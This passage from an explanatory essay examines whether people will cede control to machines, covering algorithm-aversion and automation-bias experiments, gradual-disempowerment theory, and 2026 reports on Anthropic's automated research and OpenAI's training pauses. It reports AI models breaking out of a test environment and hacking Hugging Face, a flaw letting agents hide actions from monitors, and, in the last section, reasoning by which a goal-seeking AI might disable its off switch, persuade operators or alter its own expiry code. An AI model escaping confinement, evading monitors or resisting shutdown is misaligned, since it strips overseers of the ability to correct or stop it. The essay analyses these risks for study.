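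Before choosing between the model's predictions and their own, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how far off it was. Others saw the results of their own predictions, both sets of results, or neither. The model was more accurate on average and would have earned people $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen that its predictions were better than theirs.

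Dietvorst and colleagues ran four more studies:

- 206 people did the admissions task under different payment rules.
- 410 people, and then another 1,036, ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.
- 354 people chose between the model and another participant instead of themselves.

Four of the five studies varied whether people saw the model's results, and in all four, seeing them made people less willing to use the model. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1, the effect size calculated from the published test results is about 0.38 for the first study and between 0.12 and 0.23 for the other three. These figures compare people who saw both sets of results with people who never saw the model's.

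One reason may be that people expected far too much of the model. Participants who had seen no results thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. They overestimated themselves by an even larger factor, expecting nearly 17 and getting about two, but seeing their own mistakes didn't consistently reduce their self-confidence.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise it. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, which was an average of earlier participants' answers, but some people were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. To measure how far the advice moved people, they used a standard quantity from research on advice-taking, the *weight on advice*:

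*weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Suppose somebody guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163. With a weight of 0.45 they revise their guess to 152, and with 0.30 to 149.

| Task | People | Weight on advice from an "algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
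|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone would find a date attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the photograph and dating tasks, the difference was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

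### Why do the results differ?

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to prefer the model, or were roughly indifferent, before they saw it make mistakes. People seem fairly willing to rely on a machine they know little about, but quick to lose confidence in it when it gets something wrong.

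People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on who would decide instead. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. The algorithm was chosen by 88 per cent when the alternative was another participant, but by 66 per cent when the alternative was themselves. Some apparent distrust of machines is probably just confidence in one's own judgement.

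Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals relied on advice less than the public did, largely ignoring it whether it came from an algorithm or other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The sample was small and there were only three forecasts, one of which came with poor advice, but the result suggests that experiments on the public may overestimate how readily officials would rely on a machine.

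Whether people hand over a decision can also depend on the kind of decision. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps, while many people avoid algorithms for medical decisions. However, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed an influential medical study and found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it performed better.

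Across three further studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small right to intervene may therefore make people comfortable with handing over a decision, even if that right is too limited to prevent serious mistakes.

In all of these experiments, the stakes were at most a few dollars or a hypothetical treatment. Choosing in advance whose ten predictions will determine one's pay is real delegation, unlike taking advice, where the person still gives the final answer.

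### What happens when people supervise a machine?

People can also rely on a machine too much, accepting its output when other evidence should raise doubt. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead them to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with a simulated flight. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, and half had a computer to help them. Both groups learned beforehand that the ordinary instruments were completely reliable. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

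The students with the computer had the same instruments as the other group and could have matched its results by ignoring the computer, but the extra help apparently made them check their instruments less. The students were not trained pilots, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots made both kinds of mistake too. Pilots were also likely to remember seeing evidence that had never appeared, which is a good reason to be careful with operators' accounts of an accident, even honest ones.

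In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to study each partly hidden aircraft before answering. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

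People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after getting its advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who learn more come to see its limits.

This is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got only about 53 per cent right, when guessing would have given 50. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

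Kahn and colleagues therefore looked at wrong advice that people could have checked for themselves. They compared 702 participants from the earlier study, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025. The young civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of the easier rounds.

The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and lessons about AI may explain this. But the cadets also had less reason to change their answers, because they were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent right during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

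The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. This is some evidence that people can learn to rely on a system only as much as its record justifies. It doesn't prove that training caused the difference, because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part and the two surveys were three years apart.

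### Boredom and loss of skill

Making a machine more reliable can make people worse at supervising it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions, and an operator reviews 50 a day. On average, the operator will review a mistaken decision once every 20 working days. The rest of the time, careful checking doesn't change the result, so it is hard to stay attentive. A system that made more mistakes would give the operator more practice at finding them.

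People also lose skills they don't use, or never learn them. In 2009 a sensor fault on Air France Flight 447 made the autopilot switch off over the Atlantic. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

According to Breaking Defense, the aircraft's normal computerised protections would have prevented the stall if they had stayed on. The crash therefore doesn't simply support using less automation. The crew had to take full control from the autopilot when flying was hardest, and the years in which it had worked well had done little to prepare them.

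### When is a veto useful?

A person who can overrule a machine can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Whether the veto helps depends on which happens more often. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the reviewer always catches 60 per cent of the machine's mistakes:

| Machine's mistakes per 100 decisions | Right decisions that the reviewer overrules | Mistakes after review |
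|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 per cent | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5 per cent | 6.75 |
| 1 | 2 per cent | 2.38 |

In the first row, the reviewer corrects three mistakes and adds 1.9 new ones, so the veto helps. In the second, a more suspicious reviewer adds 4.75 new mistakes and makes things worse. In the last, the reviewer is as good as in the first row, but the machine makes fewer mistakes, so the ones the reviewer catches no longer make up for the new ones.

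This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which is often false. Wrongly cancelling an attack may let a target escape, while wrongly approving one may kill a family. A reviewer who overrules many correct recommendations might still be worth having if catching the wrong ones saves lives.

But the reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the machine to catch many of its mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had a veto but no way to see that the computer had mislabeled the plane. The reviewer also has to look at the evidence. The students with a computer had reliable instruments but didn't look at them, and did worse than those without a computer.

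The reviewer also needs time. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such brief checks were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, more time per name would not have helped much, because the problem was the commanders' standard of proof.

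Finally, the reviewer needs an alternative. In 1914 the Kaiser asked his generals whether Germany could go to war with Russia without involving France. They told him it could not, because changing the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos. He had the authority to reject the plan, but his generals had not prepared another one.

Delegating to save money can create the same problem. If 20 people and Maven replace a cell with 2,000 support staff, a commander who stops trusting the software can't quickly bring all those people back. The commander can still reject individual targets, but would get far less work done with the system switched off.

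### What makes oversight work better?

Full automation may be the best choice for some tasks. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* recommends it for tasks that require no flexibility and where the system is unlikely to fail. Human oversight is more useful when conditions change and people can recognise situations the designers didn't plan for, as American officers did in the false alarm of November 1979.

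Feeling accountable seems to help, but telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier and colleagues found no significant improvement when they told pilots they would be accountable for their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and made fewer mistakes. The researchers found this link only when they analysed the results afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

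*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on cases from driving, aviation and air defence, and recommends combining training with better design and procedures. It adds that the most effective designs make people engage with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

One approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. They then can't rely on its answer instead of examining the case themselves, and any disagreement is obvious. This takes longer and gives up some of the savings that made automation attractive, so it makes most sense for decisions that are rare or irreversible.

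Another is to test the supervisors while they work. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag. This gives screeners regular practice at finding something they might otherwise never see, and shows managers how often screeners miss it.

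## What do these cases show about ceding control to AI?

In most stories about an AI catastrophe, a machine takes power from people. The history of missiles, markets and nuclear command suggests that people might simply hand it over:

1. People have delegated grave decisions to machines when they expected to gain by it.
2. AI will make delegation worthwhile in many more areas.
3. So people will cede control to AI willingly, and no machine will have to seize it.

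The first premise is sound if it means "often" rather than "always". The second is a forecast. The conclusion is stronger than the two premises justify, because someone can delegate many decisions and still be in control. An airline that uses autopilots on every flight can still ground its fleet. The argument needs another step to get from delegation to a loss of control, and its supporters propose different ones.

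### Accidents, escalation and dependence

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig predicts that the American military will sometimes lose control of what it creates. He expects mishaps, sabotage and "emergent effects", behaviour that appears only when complicated systems interact. Having better weapons deters attacks but doesn't prevent mistakes. Rivals also copy new technology quickly and may spend less on safety. In this account, people adopt the technology for good reasons and lose some control without wanting to.

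Danzig expects some loss of control, but he evidently still favours the military going ahead with AI. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon needed "to get out of bed" on AI.

Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides react to each other faster than anyone can stop them. Defense One gives an example involving computer networks. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's software traces the intrusion and attacks A's computers, A's software hits back, and the fighting spreads to new networks as old ones go down. Officials who notice can order their own side to stop, but they might decide not to, because stopping would leave their country exposed if the other side carried on.

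Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armed forces would push people to hand more and more power to AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this into a theory that doesn't depend on an accident or a war. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

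Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more than it appears to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every government could end up in that position, and people would still have votes but less bargaining power.

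In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich while AI makes a growing share of the decisions. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't meet their basic needs.

### Were the old machines too simple to count?

Missile seekers, Waddell & Reed's selling program and Perimeter all followed narrow rules. A company that lets a program sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume has not agreed to let it run a pension fund. The record contains almost no examples of people giving a machine a broad, open-ended job, which weakens the argument from precedent.

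However, people had few chances to refuse machines more control. The old machines were narrow partly because engineers couldn't build anything else. In 2010, for example, nobody could have sold Waddell & Reed a program that would judge whether selling was wise, so we can't tell whether the company would have used one.

Broader systems are also harder to predict. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The selling program of 2010 followed its formula exactly, whereas OpenAI described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Behaviour like this gives people a reason to delegate less, but it also makes delegating riskier if they do it anyway.

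People wrote the rules for the older systems and could change them, as regulators did after the Flash Crash, but they did so only between crises. Changing a modern AI model's behaviour is also less straightforward than editing a formula. Its developers have to retrain it or give it new instructions, then test whether the change works in situations they didn't anticipate.

### Refusals, recoveries and missing cases

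The Soviet military's apparent refusal of an automatic trigger is the best counterexample to the idea that people always delegate decisions to machines. The trigger would have handled the gravest decision of all, and the engineers had a design ready. But the military gave up little by refusing, since a crew in a bunker could do the same job in the time available. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of what people will do when keeping a person in control means losing.

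In the 2010 Flash Crash, most share prices recovered within the hour, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. This is much more reassuring about markets than about a flash war. The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini at once, but no organisation can halt two countries' networks that way, and nobody can reverse a missile strike.

The way these cases are chosen is also a problem, since people write books about the Flash Crash and the Dead Hand because they are striking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers proposed delegating 100 serious decisions to machines and officials rejected 70 of the proposals. Three of the 30 that went ahead failed spectacularly, and historians wrote about those three and one of the rejected proposals.

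| | What happened | What the histories contain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 30 of 100 | 3 of 4 |
| Accepted proposals that failed badly | 3 of 30 | 3 of 3 |

Officials usually refused to hand control to machines, and 27 of the 30 delegations went fine. The histories exaggerate both how willing people are to delegate and how dangerous it is.

These cases could overstate or understate how willing people are to cede control to machines. An official who vetoes a project may leave no record, but neither does an office that lets software approve routine payments. The cases can show that people sometimes delegate grave decisions, but not how often they do so.

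### One decision, many decisions and no way back

"Ceding control" can mean at least three things, and the record supports them to very different degrees.

The smallest is ceding a single decision. The evidence for this is overwhelming, and some of it concerns life and death.

Ceding many decisions at once is a larger step, and stock markets are its nearest precedent. Thousands of firms each gave some of their trading to programs, and within a few years programs did most of the trading. No government or exchange chose to create a market that people couldn't follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar across the whole economy. They write that companies that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and that AI has an advantage no earlier worker had, because a company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power.

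The largest risk is losing the power to take decisions back, which can happen even when each delegation is reversible by itself. Suppose a company gives 20 kinds of work to AI and keeps ten people who can still do any of it by hand. Each kind of work needs five people, so the company can take back any two at once, but not three. If the same model does all 20, a single fault could force the company to take back all of them on the same day.

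Kulveit and colleagues describe how the ten people might become fewer. If AI is expected to do a job soon, young people have little reason to spend years learning it, and employers have little reason to pay for the training. Expecting automation then helps bring it about. Danzig makes a similar point about the computer networks that armed forces already rely on. Their poor security shows how hard it is to regain control over a technology after becoming dependent on it, and he thinks it may be impossible.

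None of the cases is a full example of this third stage. Trading comes closest, since no exchange can easily slow the race for speed on its own, but regulators still limited what the programs could do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people kept some influence through every earlier upheaval because the system still depended on them, and that AI could be the first technology to change that. If they are right, regulators' past successes are weak evidence about the future, but for the same reason, the old cases can't be used to support the theory.

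In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in the theory's gradual scenarios each change reinforces the next and nothing pushes back. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without strikes, elections or serious conflict, which is not how people have usually responded to upheaval. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank, so the fight over AI could begin well before AI is powerful enough to take over anything.

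Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but doubt it will be enough. For example, a government could tax AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. This would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because those people would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also spend some of their AI profits on lobbying against limits, as tobacco companies did with theirs.

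This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that it will fail. Jedlička is right that the theory leaves out much of what people might do, though he doesn't show that they will act in time. Part of the dispute can be tested. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and a lasting collapse in that share would support them.

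### How much work has Anthropic handed to Claude?

AI companies are a useful place to look for delegation to AI because they have the newest systems and know the most about them. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The figure uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

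- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, or "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds the problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it to use with no human involvement.

Anthropic put over 90 per cent of its AI research and development at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. If the figure is right, a quarter of the work in six months is a remarkably fast change. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a prototype, and the company used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might credit AI with more than it did, or miss what people contributed in conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the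 risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of any standard method.

In August about 30,000 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed records of the agents' work afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 a week for further automatic review and passed roughly 50 of them to people.

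Business Today reports that this second system flags one or two records in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million records a week. People saw about one in every one to two million through this route, not counting engineers who supervise their own agents directly. Even so, Anthropic has delegated much of the checking as well as the work. A program makes nearly all the decisions about whether to stop an agent's action, because no staff could read a billion of them.

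METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Human researchers remain in control of development, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

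Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. People tend to be poor judges of this, and the figure came from informal polls and interviews. But it could be true without making the whole company 12 times faster. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half as it was. The total then speeds up by a factor of

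*1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8*

Even if AI did its half instantly, overall speed would only double. To go faster, the company would have to speed up the half that people still do, or give some of it to AI. This is how a sensible company might end up delegating its safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

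METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust.

In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. People who plan to take back control at a certain point need to know when they have reached it, and here two well-informed groups could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

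Experts also disagree about how much this matters. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a 2025 workshop where some saw the beginnings of fully automated research and others saw a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, supports a position in between. It found that Claude was as good as skilled people at running an experiment somebody had specified, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose what to pursue. If so, Anthropic has delegated more of the work of running experiments than of deciding what to research.

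Evidence about ordinary businesses is thinner. In September 2025 Anthropic found that 77 per cent of business uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, in which people hand over a task instead of working through it with the model. The figure was about 50 per cent on its chat website. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that collaborative use had grown to just over half of conversations on the website, while automation still dominated on the programming interface.

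These figures cover only one supplier's customers, and companies use a programming interface largely because they want to automate something. Much of the traffic was coding and office work. The figures show, unsurprisingly, that businesses readily hand tasks to AI when mistakes do little harm, but they don't show how many would let an agent approve a loan or dismiss an employee.

### OpenAI's pauses

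There was also good evidence that same year that people can pull back. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later wrote that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer.

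In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to pause, so the pauses count against the idea that competition makes it impossible to stop. They also went further than the responses to most failures in earlier decades. The US Army, for example, took its Patriots off automatic fire after they shot down the first friendly aircraft, but kept the computers running in automatic mode.

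But the pauses were short and partial. OpenAI wrote that the August pause "did not halt all research". Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company was fixing its safeguards so that it could continue training, not deciding whether to give the work back to people.

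OpenAI also delegated part of the repair to AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. This was probably the best way to find them, but it also means that the company relied on AI to judge whether it was safe to keep using AI.

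METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. This matters because a company can only pause in response to what it notices. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

A pause by one company also does little if its rivals continue. Anthropic has said it would stop if they verifiably did the same, according to The Decoder. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading AI companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Jedlička says the gradual theories leave out this kind of pushback. So far the companies have agreed more about wanting to slow down than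 about doing it, and development at Anthropic had sped up, according to METR's November report.

The pauses also came early, when stopping was still manageable. OpenAI lost time and money, but the rest of the economy was barely affected. A hospital or tax office would find it much harder to withdraw an AI system if it had already let go of the people who used to do the work. The events of 2026 show that a developer can pause its work on a new model, but they provide little evidence about whether a society could stop using one that it relied on.

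### What if the machine doesn't want to be switched off?

The largest gap in these cases is that none of the machines tried to keep people from stopping it. An Exocet missile could not represent the possibility of being called back. Knight Capital's faulty program kept trading through every attempt to fix it only because the engineers didn't understand the fault. When people failed to stop these machines, the cause was always too little time, too little information or a physical limit, such as a missile already in flight.

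A system that pursues a goal might resist being switched off, because it usually won't reach the goal once it is off. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and none if it stops. A plan that includes disabling the switch, or persuading the operator not to use it, then scores better than one that doesn't, unless the designers have given the system a reason to accept being stopped. This doesn't require the system to fear death or resent its makers.

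We need experiments, rather than the history of missiles, to find out whether real AI systems reason this way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are not a direct test either, because breaking out of a test environment is different from resisting a shutdown. However, an agent that can break out has more ways to try to resist being shut down.

Past recoveries are less reassuring when the failing system can adapt. The bugs at Knight and Dhahran stayed the same while engineers worked on them, so whatever the engineers learned brought them closer to a solution. A system that detected their efforts could change its behaviour in response. Danzig suggested in Breaking Defense that designers could build in an off switch like the one in Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and was set to shut down after a certain time. An expiry date is a sensible precaution because it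 works even if nobody notices a problem. But he also pointed out that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might copy itself or change its own code, in which case the expiry date would protect people only if the system did not alter it.
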